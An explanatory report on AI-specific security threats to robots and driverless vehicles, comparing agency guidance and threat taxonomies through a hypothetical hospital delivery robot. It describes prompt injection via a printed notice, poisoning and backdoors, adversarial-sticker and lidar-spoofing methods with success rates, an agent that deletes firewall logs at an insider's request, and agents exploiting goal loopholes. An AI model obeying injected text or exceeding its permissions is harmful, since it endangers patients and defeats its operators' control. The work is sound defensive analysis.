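# Security threats specific to AI systems, and controls on permissions and data in robots and autonomous vehicles

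## What do security agencies mean by a threat specific to AI?

Since 2023, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, led by those of the United States, Britain and Australia, has published a series of documents on the security of AI systems. An AI-specific threat is an attack that exploits how a model learns or interprets its inputs, rather than a flaw that any software could have. A model is a program that learned its task from examples, and an AI system contains one or more of them. A model that learned to recognise doors from photographs may mistake a poster for a door, and there is no written rule for an engineer to correct.

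Most of the agencies' advice concerns office software and industrial plants. But the same kinds of models now steer robots, driverless vehicles and drones, where a wrong output can make the machine move in the wrong way. How well the advice applies to these machines depends partly on what is inside them.

### The parts of an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or drone that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person deciding each one. A hypothetical example with typical parts is a hospital delivery robot, a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. A nurse tells it aloud where to go, and the maker's cloud service manages the whole fleet.

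Information comes in through sensors. The *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists a driverless vehicle's sensors as cameras, radar, acoustic sensors, satellite positioning, and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. The hospital robot has cameras, lidar and a microphone. A perception model turns the raw readings into a description, such as a bed on the left, a person walking this way, or the words of the nurse's order. A planner then decides what to do, such as which corridor to take or whether to wait for the lift. Many times a second, a motion controller converts the plan into speeds and steering angles, which the motors carry out. Each movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so the parts form a loop. The survey *Navigating Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats this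 continuous feedback as what separates AI with a body from AI that exists only as software.

The robot has two external connections. It uses the cloud link to receive jobs and send back telemetry, which is data about itself and its surroundings. The maker uses the update channel to replace the robot's software, including the models.

Older industrial robots had much less of this. *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (周, 蔡 and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's national cybersecurity standards committee on security standards for AI-driven industrial robots, describes the older kind as running a fixed program, usually behind a fence. The newer machines perceive, decide and learn, and work among people. Some designs also merge the middle of the chain by using a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a worded instruction directly into robot movements, with no separate planner for an engineer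 to inspect. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now drive robots too, and those robots have the same weaknesses as chatbots.

### An ordinary flaw and an AI-specific one

An attacker who steals the password to the fleet's cloud console could send the hospital robot to the wrong ward. Any online service could suffer the same kind of attack, and the hospital's IT department knows how to fix it. An attacker could also stick a printed pattern beside a door, causing the robot's perception model to misidentify the isolation room as the pharmacy. This second attack involves no break-in, and the software runs exactly as built, so an ordinary security patch would have nothing to fix.

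Security researchers call the second sort of attack adversarial machine learning. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, defines it broadly. The definition covers weaknesses in a machine learning system's hardware, software, workflows and supply chains, so a tampered library for loading models could count. The NCSC's earlier *Principles for the security of machine learning* is narrower and limits the new attacks to those that exploit the "underlying information processing algorithms and workflows". The narrower definition is more useful for deciding which defences will work, but attackers can also use conventional methods, such as stealing a password to reach the training data.

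The agencies also distinguish security from physical safety. In their guidance on operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as factory lines or traffic signals), CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre use "safety" only for preventing harm to people and property, and "security" for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A robot that leaks recordings from a ward has a security problem but can still be physically safe. It can also become unsafe without any attacker, for example if its brakes wear out. An attack on information that causes a collision is more troublesome because it is both a security and a safety problem.

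周 and colleagues instead divide the field into four parts: the physical safety of the machine's body, the security of its networks and data, the robustness of its control system, and the trustworthiness of its "cognition", meaning its learned models and decision logic. AI-specific threats fall mostly in the last part, but they also affect the machine's body.

### Manipulation, poisoning and misuse

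Input manipulation means changing the images, sound or text a model receives, but not the model itself, so that it makes a wrong decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Engaging with AI* (2024) includes two such attacks, adversarial examples and prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. The Centre gives the example of a copyrighted song sped up a little so that it passes a music service's automatic check but listeners still recognise it. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model processes, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. The Centre uses the term more loosely, to include users who openly talk ChatGPT out of its own restrictions. For the hospital robot, a sticker on a door could be an adversarial example, and a sentence on a notice board could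 be a prompt injection if the camera picks it up.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can insert new data, alter existing data, or rely on the developer to collect from a source that is already bad. Attackers can also tamper with the data used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, or with the feedback users give. A poisoned model may perform worse, or it may carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the hospital robot's maker retrains its models on recordings from customers' corridors, anyone who can stage a scene in a corridor can add to the training data. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), from the US National Security Agency, lists poisoned data beside two other risks, the data supply chain and data drift. Drift can happen without an attacker. For example, if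 the hospital repaints its wards, a model that learned from the old ones makes more mistakes.

Misuse is getting a working system to use its real abilities for a purpose its operator has not authorised. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, NSA (2024) and its partners warn that attackers may "co-opt deployed AI systems" in this way. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, gives an example involving agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and to act through other software. An organisation lets an agent install patches on all its devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, although the insider had no right to delete anything. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which an attacker gets a trusted program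 with wider access than their own to act for them. The same thing would happen if a visitor talked the hospital robot, which can open doors and carries drugs, into delivering to the lobby.

Misuse includes both AI-specific and ordinary attacks. A thief with the console password, for example, can use the robot's real abilities for an unauthorised purpose without fooling a model. Agencies and AI companies also speak of misuse when criminals use an AI service to attack somebody else, for instance by writing phishing emails, and the victim may own no AI at all. *Careful Adoption* separates the two meanings when it notes that industry reports emphasise "platform misuse" over threats unique to agents. For the security of robots and vehicles, the relevant meaning is the first, misuse of the machine itself.

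The agencies' lists are looser than these definitions. CISA's summary of *Engaging with AI* lists six threats: data poisoning, input manipulation, hallucinations (false statements made up by a model), privacy and intellectual property threats, the theft of models and training data, and the re-identification of people in anonymised data. The list includes hallucination, which is a fault rather than an attack, and leaves out misuse.

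### What the agencies have published, and for whom

Six joint documents make up the core of the guidance.

| Date | Document | Lead agencies | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | UK NCSC and CISA | Providers of AI systems |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with AI* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that use AI |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | Organisations running AI that others built, on their own premises or in a private cloud |
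| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | Organisations using AI in their operations |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |

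Agencies from eighteen countries signed the 2023 guidelines, and seventeen outside organisations contributed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The list includes no robot manufacturer or carmaker. The 2026 text comes from a smaller group, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the text as the partnership's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents (*Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Singapore followed in June 2026 with an addendum on agents to its own AI security guidelines.

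The agencies "recommend" and "encourage" all of this, but a company breaks no rule merely by ignoring their advice. Binding duties for road vehicles and robots come from vehicle and product law.

Neither document's declared scope fits the hospital robot well. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from NSA and its partners, excludes organisations that only use AI systems "deployed by others", which describes the hospital if the maker runs the models in its own cloud. The operational technology guidance comes closer because it covers computers that move physical things, and it briefly mentions vehicle traffic, robotics and autonomous driving. A hospital may well count as critical infrastructure, too. But the guidance describes a plant, with small predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business network, far from the equipment. It adds that language models "almost certainly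 should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. A robot that takes spoken orders, however, can have a language model one or two steps from the motors.

*Careful Adoption* is the most detailed of the six documents on what an AI system may do, but it pays the least attention to machines that move. By its own description, it focuses mainly on agents built on large language models and discusses introducing them into IT environments. Its five scenarios involve procurement, customer support, software patching, agents that delegate to one another, and payments or record-keeping. For governance in operational technology, it refers readers to the December 2025 document. It also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which seems to rule out carrying medicines past patients.

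### Has any agency written about AI-driven robots?

South Korea has come closest, with security manuals for ships, space systems and robots that its science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency released in March 2026. DigitalToday reported that the robot manual sets out countermeasures for industrial, service and medical robots, with a checklist and an explanatory guide, so it would cover the hospital robot. The Asia Business Daily's *Security Guides for Shipping, Space, and Robotics Industries Released* presents the manuals as preparation for "physical AI". But the ministry says it aligned the robot model with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, and both are general cybersecurity rules. Neither press account mentions adversarial examples or poisoned training data, so the guidance seems to be more about robots than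 about their AI models.

Other guidance covers robots and vehicles only in part. CISA's vehicle guide dates from 2021 and grew out of an internal study the year before, according to the *November 2021 Community Call* (2021) of Auto-ISAC, the car industry's body for sharing threat information. The guide includes one clearly AI-specific scenario, in which someone alters a stop sign with paint and reflective stickers. It mostly recommends familiar measures such as staff training, software updates, locked storage and checks for tampering. The British NCSC's *Machine learning principles* explicitly exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because developers build such systems so differently. This is an awkward gap for robots, as 周 and colleagues name reinforcement learning among the main methods by which AI-driven industrial machines make decisions. NSA's public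 list of documents, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, has no entries on robots from July to 23 November 2026.

Standards bodies have only recently started work on embodied AI. 周 and colleagues found no country with a policy dedicated to the security of industrial embodied AI, and no complete set of standards under that name, though they list a 2025 Chinese standard on information security for service robots. In June 2026, ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) proposed a pathway towards future standards. Drafting of global guidelines for industrial machines began on 17 July 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

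### The case for treating it as ordinary cybersecurity

The agencies argue that AI security belongs inside existing security frameworks and should not be a separate discipline. *Careful Adoption* makes this argument most fully. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks, so they face the threats that any IT system faces. The distinction between AI and non-AI security risks also fades as organisations build AI into more of what they do. Organisations can therefore apply practices that already work, such as secure design, layered defences, identity and access controls, monitoring and incident response. NSA and its partners said more bluntly in 2024 that "Models are software". They also want the person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity to be accountable for its AI systems.

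Of the six attack scenarios in CISA's vehicle guide, only the one involving a stop sign depends on how a model interprets its surroundings. The other five go through a network, a key signal, a supplier, a fleet's anti-theft system or a diagnostic port. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* similarly predicts that attackers targeting robots and vehicles are likely to go after credentials, cloud services and update channels. For a hospital, changing a console's factory-set password is therefore a higher priority than guarding against stickers that could fool a model.

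The argument is incomplete, however, as the agencies partly acknowledge. They write that rules designed for human staff do not always suit autonomous agents, and that security tools and standards for agents remain immature. A deeper difficulty is that much of ordinary security involves checking where data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. Signatures and encryption can do that for a command from the fleet console, but not for the corridor a robot is moving through. A genuine camera can send an accurate picture of a deceptive sign over a secure link.

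The agencies' definitions also leave out movement. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of information, and none of them covers the safety of a person standing in front of a robot. In their 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and CISA advise treating AI security risks as critical where a compromise could cause physical damage, but they don't explain how to handle those risks in a moving machine. NSA and its partners recommend having a way to cut all inbound connections to an AI system in a major incident. That largely resolves the incident for a chatbot, but the safety of a vehicle at speed still depends on what it does next by itself.

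Security teams also can't simply hand the problem to safety engineers, whose methods often assume that faults happen by accident. 周 and colleagues describe an attacker who disguises the vibration of a worn gear as normal operation, so that the maintenance system raises its alarm too late. A designer who planned for wear and sabotage separately would miss this attack. *Careful Adoption* suggests one method that fits, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in its advice on future risks, along with an extension for security. The method looks for hazards in the interactions between components as well as in the components themselves. The agencies recommend it for software agents, though engineers developed it for physical systems such as aircraft.

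## How do the main threat taxonomies classify attacks on AI systems?

A threat taxonomy is a systematic list of attacks that helps a security team anticipate how a system could be attacked. The best-known AI taxonomies come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the software security foundation OWASP, and the agencies behind the May 2026 guidance on agents. All of them grew out of work on software, but a survey from August 2026 adds a scheme for robots.

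Each scheme sorts attacks by a different property, which a single example shows most easily. Someone might pin up a printed notice in a hospital corridor directing delivery robots to a different ward. A robot's camera reads the words correctly, but the language model that plans its route treats them as an order, and the robot takes blood samples to the wrong ward.

### NIST: what the attacker wants, controls and knows

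*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The March 2025 edition, which is still current, separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces new content such as text. The hospital robot may contain both, for example a model that recognises doors and a language model that interprets orders.

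An attack can take place during training or after deployment. The attacker may want an availability breakdown, where the system stops serving its users; an integrity violation, where it produces the output the attacker wants; or a privacy compromise, where it leaks training data or details of the model. For generative systems, the scheme adds misuse, where an attacker gets around the developer's limits on harmful uses.

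An attacker's access to a predictive model may include control over some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives once deployed. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. Backdoors typically require some control over both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and then present it. Attacks also range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about how it works inside.

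These distinctions are most useful to people who test models. A white-box test shows how well the robot's perception model would withstand a worst-case attacker, while a black-box test is closer to what a visitor in the corridor could do. But NIST leaves ordinary cyberattacks, such as the use of a stolen console password, to other taxonomies. It also has no separate category for physical harm, so sending samples to the wrong ward and steering the robot into a patient would both be integrity violations.

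### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

ATLAS is a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems, built to complement ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary networks. It groups attacks first by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given step (such as getting in or stealing data), and then by technique, the method used to reach that goal. Its case studies show how the steps fit together. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September 2025. The training organisation EC-Council counts 16 tactics and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

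Each technique also has a maturity level. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. These levels help in assessing threats to robots, because many attacks on robots have been demonstrated only in laboratories.

ATLAS works best on attacks with several steps. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks without continuous supervision, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques could stop several attacks. ATLAS is much less useful for the corridor notice, because the attacker doesn't need to steal an account or cross a network.

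The catalogue's recent growth also reflects who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents and language models. They thank sixteen companies, mostly banks, consultancies and IT firms. The list includes Siemens and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, but no carmaker and no company that mainly builds robots.

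### OWASP: which risks to tackle first

OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks for developers who want to know which to address first. According to SC Media, the August 2026 list for language-model applications is, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up cost or load), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the databases that models search, and improper handling of outputs.

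A separate list covers agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name its ten risks:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
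10. Rogue agents

They attach a real incident to most of these, and every incident involves office or programming software.

The rankings for language models used to rest entirely on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Prompt injection ranks first, but it would not make the list on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare, and no one can tell from the incident records which explanation is correct.

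The lists also mix methods, such as prompt injection, with design weaknesses, such as excessive agency, and results, such as information disclosure. One attack can therefore appear under several entries. This matters little when the lists are used to set priorities, but it makes them poorly suited to counting attacks.

### The agencies' five groups: where an organisation is exposed

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents by the part of an organisation's arrangements that fails:

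- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions once at start-up and then relies on the old answer.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something unexpected or harmful, whether by itself or because someone manipulated it.
- **Structure:** connections between agents, tools and outside components let a fault spread.
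- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which component or decision caused an outcome.

This grouping suits managers, who can assign each group to a team. It is less useful for analysing an attack, because prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial examples all fall under behaviour, together with agents that find loopholes in their goals without any attacker. The groups also overlap. The guidance explains the confused deputy under privilege, but puts its firewall-log example, which follows the same pattern, under behaviour. Its recommendations are organised by stage instead, from design through development and deployment to operation, so identifying the risk group doesn't lead straight to a control.

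### A scheme for robots: where the attack gets in

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attack by the first trust boundary in the robot's control loop that the attacker directly breaks. A trust boundary is a point where one part of the system accepts what another part supplies, and information crosses one each time it passes from one stage of the loop to the next.

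It writes an attack as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is that first boundary, M the method, P the path through later parts of the system, and E the final effect. Separating these solves a real problem. "Backdoor" and "prompt injection" are names for methods, and the same method can enter a robot in several places. A wrong movement is an effect, and almost any attack can end in one.

The survey defines twelve attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can get in, and groups them into five layers. It codes 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences from the research literature up to 15 August 2026.

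| Layer | Attack surface | Example in the hospital robot | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, data and components before deployment | Corridor recordings used for retraining | 16 | 12 |
| External information | User instructions | The nurse's spoken order | 15 | 8 |
| External information | Context and memory | Saved notes from past deliveries | 2 | 2 |
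| External information | Physical semantic environment | Notices and door signs | 10 | 5 |
| External information | Perception and sensors | Camera, lidar and microphone signals | 29 | 20 |
| External information | World state and localisation | The robot's position on its map | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | The model's intermediate steps | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Task planning | The order of stops | 17 | 22 |
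| Cognition and decision | Action and tool interfaces | A command to open a door | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Internal messaging, networks and outside services | The cloud link | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | Another robot's report of a blocked corridor | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | Execution control | Motor commands and the emergency stop | 5 | 18 |

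Attack research concentrates on sensors and action interfaces, each of which appears in half of the attack records. Defence research focuses more on action interfaces, which appear in three-quarters of the defence records. Researchers who can't fully trust the model put a final check between it and the motors. This check can stop a collision, but it may not detect that a robot is driving smoothly and safely to the wrong ward.

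A record can carry several codes, so the counts include every surface an attack touches, even though the classification itself depends on the first surface. All 29 attack records for action interfaces carry at least one other code, and many of those attacks start with a prompt or an image. The peak for action interfaces therefore shows where attacks lead more than where they begin.

Networks and outside services look neglected, with two defence records in the survey, although Computer Weekly expects attackers to target them. Part of that gap comes from how the survey selected work. It covers robots built on large general-purpose models and includes conventional robot security only as an extension, so it would have left out most existing work on securing networks. Liu and colleagues warn that the figures measure academic attention, not how likely an attack is.

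### The corridor notice in every scheme

| Scheme | How it classifies the notice | Defence it suggests first |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, an integrity violation against a deployed generative system | Train and test the model to ignore instructions in material it only reads |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, as one step in an attack | Block a step the attacker can't do without |
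| OWASP, language models | Prompt injection, plus excessive agency if the robot can change its destination unaided | Limit what the model can do after someone has fooled it |
| OWASP, agents | Agent goal hijack | Confirm a changed goal with the person who set it |
| Joint guidance on agents | Behaviour risk | Filter inputs for injected instructions, and compare the current goal with the approved one |
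| Liu and colleagues | Physical semantic environment | Let notices inform the robot but never override the nurse's order |

The defences for NIST, ATLAS and OWASP's agent list are inferred from how each scheme classifies attacks, while those for the other three follow the documents' own advice.

All six treat the notice as a problem with what the system accepts as an instruction, so none would lead the hospital to replace the camera. They differ on how much it matters where the instruction appears. NIST calls an injection "indirect" when the instructions arrive in material the model reads, which would include an email, a web page or a sheet of paper. The survey classes the notice under physical surroundings and a retrieved web page under context and memory. That distinction is useful to a hospital because it can filter a robot's web access but not what the robot sees in the corridors.

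Small changes to the case also move it between categories:

- If the paper carries a pattern that makes the camera's model misread a door, the survey classes it as an attack on perception, and NIST as evasion, its term for attacks that use adversarial examples.
- If someone trained the model in advance to react to the notice, the entry point is the supply chain.
- If a visitor gives the robot a false order aloud, it is the user's instruction channel.
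- If a thief uses the console password, it is the network and outside services, and NIST's scheme doesn't apply.

The samples reach the wrong ward each time, but the hospital would have to fix something different.

A false ward sign is harder to classify. The robot reads it correctly, so it seems to belong with the notice under the physical semantic environment. But the survey describes the failure in that category as giving surrounding text an authority it should not have, and a delivery robot has good reason to rely on ward signs. Refusing to take orders from signs would not help. The robot would have to check the sign against its map, a defence the survey discusses under world state.

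### Does a shared taxonomy improve defence?

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports from its own experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. MITRE's work on OpenClaw supports the use of taxonomies more concretely, since the mapping produced something a defender could act on. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft and Nvidia refer to their project's earlier documents and that GoDaddy has put its proposed naming service for agents into production. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new language-model list in two days. This uptake is evidence that practitioners want such lists, but showing that they suffer fewer or milder attacks as a result would require comparing teams that use a taxonomy with similar teams that don't.

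The joint guidance recommends OWASP's material and ATLAS for threat modelling, but says that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and ATLAS focus on weaknesses of language models, so some attacks unique to agents "may not be fully captured or addressed". This criticism was already a little out of date when it appeared in May 2026. OWASP had published its list for agents five months earlier, and the guidance includes it in its references. MITRE had added its first techniques for agents to ATLAS in September 2025, and more by April 2026.

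The gap is wider for robots, because neither OWASP list has an entry for a misleading lidar signal or a forged position on a map. A team checking the hospital robot against the agent list could complete all ten items without considering either attack. OWASP now maps its language-model list to NIST, ATLAS and its own agent list, which helps teams translate between them, but the mapping doesn't cover attacks missing from all of them. Carmakers also have to reconcile these lists with the one in UN Regulation 155.

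A team securing a robot would do better to start with the survey's twelve surfaces, because they at least lead the team to consider every part of the machine. The team can then use NIST's categories to specify what access and knowledge a tester should assume at each surface. It would still have to add the physical consequences itself, because all six schemes give the same label to a wrong turn in an empty corridor and a wrong turn at the top of a staircase.

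## How can an attacker manipulate what a machine perceives?

An attacker can change how an object looks so that a model misclassifies it, feed a sensor a false signal, or place an instruction where a language model will read or hear it. Only the false signal corrupts the data before it reaches a model.

### Adversarial examples

To a perception model, an image is a long list of numbers, several for each pixel. The attacker looks for a small change to that list that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible:

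maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change to the image. The loss, L, grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows, often set small enough that people won't notice the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

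Suppose the hospital robot told doors apart by only two features, how green the door is (g) and how prominent its warning label is (w), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes 4g − 6w + 1. It reports the pharmacy if the result is positive and the isolation room if it is negative. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05.

| What the camera records | g | w | Score | Model's answer |
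|---|---|---|---|---|
| The isolation room door | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 | Isolation room |
| The same door after the attack | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.10 | Pharmacy |
| The altered door from further away, with half the change visible | 0.425 | 0.475 | −0.15 | Isolation room |

The strongest attack makes the door slightly greener and the label slightly fainter, because both changes raise the score. Together they shift it by 0.05 × (4 + 6) = 0.5, which is more than the original margin of 0.4. The shift equals ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so it grows with the number of features. In a weighted sum of a million pixel values, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing each value by only 0.001 could shift the score by 10. Real models are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like a weighted sum over small changes, so an alteration too faint for a person to see can be enough to change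 the result.

The last row of the table shows the difficulty of doing this in a real corridor. An attacker who can't edit the camera's image has to print something, and the robot will see it from many positions. Liu and colleagues list viewing angle, distance, lighting and objects in the way among the constraints on physical attacks. Attackers usually respond by confining the change to a patch, such as a sticker, and letting it be conspicuous. They then choose the patch p that works best on average over many viewing conditions t:

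maximise the average over t of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y)

A(x, p, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in as it would look under condition t. A patch made to work from every viewpoint is usually less effective from any one viewpoint than a patch made for that viewpoint.

Researchers have studied these attacks for about a decade. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates an attack on the iCub robot's vision system to 2017 and the best-known sticker attack on traffic signs, Robust Physical Perturbations, to 2018. Later methods replaced the stickers with projected light, lasers and shadows, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). Most of these attacks targeted models that researchers ran themselves.

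### Do sign attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published sticker attacks, meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team optimised the stickers against two public AI models and relied on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and supported sign type, driving past the sign three times for each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

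Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, so the attacks worked in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. Both successful combinations involved the same car's stop-sign function. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between academic models.

One possible reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars store signs they have detected. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and these three cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign if it detects it even briefly. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

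Wang and colleagues also worked out what memory does to an attack's chances. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and write f₁ to f_m for the attack's success rate in each stretch:

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m)

If an attacker succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stretches, they hide a real sign 3% of the time but get a false one accepted 97% of the time. The team then tested the three hiding attacks outdoors on the models they were designed for.

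| Hiding attack | Average success per video frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The multiplication assumes that the stretches are independent. A sticker that works at 25 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 20 metres too, so the true figures may be higher than these estimates.

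The low attack success rate on commercial cars is reassuring only for the situation tested. At the 5 mph used in the tests, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with under three seconds at 25 mph, so it had far more chances to detect the sign than it would in normal traffic. The tests recorded whether each car displayed the sign, not whether it would have braked, and on commercial cars they included only attacks that hide a sign. For attacks that create false signs, the estimated success rate against academic models with memory was 64%, even when the attacker had optimised on a different model.

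### False signals to sensors

Lidar times how long its laser pulses take to return. If the receiver accepts laser light from another source, an attacker can add false echoes that look like an obstacle, or overwhelm the real echoes so that an obstacle goes undetected. Satellite positioning is similarly vulnerable because a receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. Strong or patterned light can mislead a camera. Engineers call these attacks spoofing when they produce a false reading and jamming when they leave no usable reading.

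Early lidar attacks worked in laboratories or on vehicles moving at walking pace. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane, using a laser device beside a private road that tracked a car with a lidar on its roof, starting from about 110 metres away. They recorded four approaches at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

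Hiding a person from a lidar scan doesn't necessarily cause a collision, so the team also attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car when it wasn't under attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when it was. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These were low-speed demonstrations, so they don't give a crash rate. The equipment was also expensive, and its operator needed a clear view of the lidar.

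A robot can also use lidar to work out where it is, by comparing each scan with earlier ones to calculate how far it has moved. False echoes can distort this comparison. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes tests on real ground vehicles in which three popular positioning algorithms were off by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. Attacks of this kind used to depend on places with few distinctive features, so buildings seemed safer because their walls and corners give the software plenty to match.

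*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that robots are vulnerable inside buildings too. The attack's false echoes imitate a structure that shifts between scans by amounts the matching software still accepts, so the errors build up. In simulation, with the laser at 100 positions along each of three courses, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for an older method. An error of that size could make the hospital robot stop at the wrong door. The researchers also recorded a real indoor attack on a sensor unit like that of a small mobile robot, then ran three algorithms 100 times each on the recording. Nearly every run failed. The runs differed only in the software's random starting values, so they show that the algorithms fail reliably on this recording, but not that the attack would also work elsewhere.

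Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors redirected a lidar's beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones, and caused Autoware to drive hazardously. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure. Hospitals have a lot of glass and polished steel, so their robots need to handle false lidar readings even when nobody is attacking them.

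### Instructions in the surroundings

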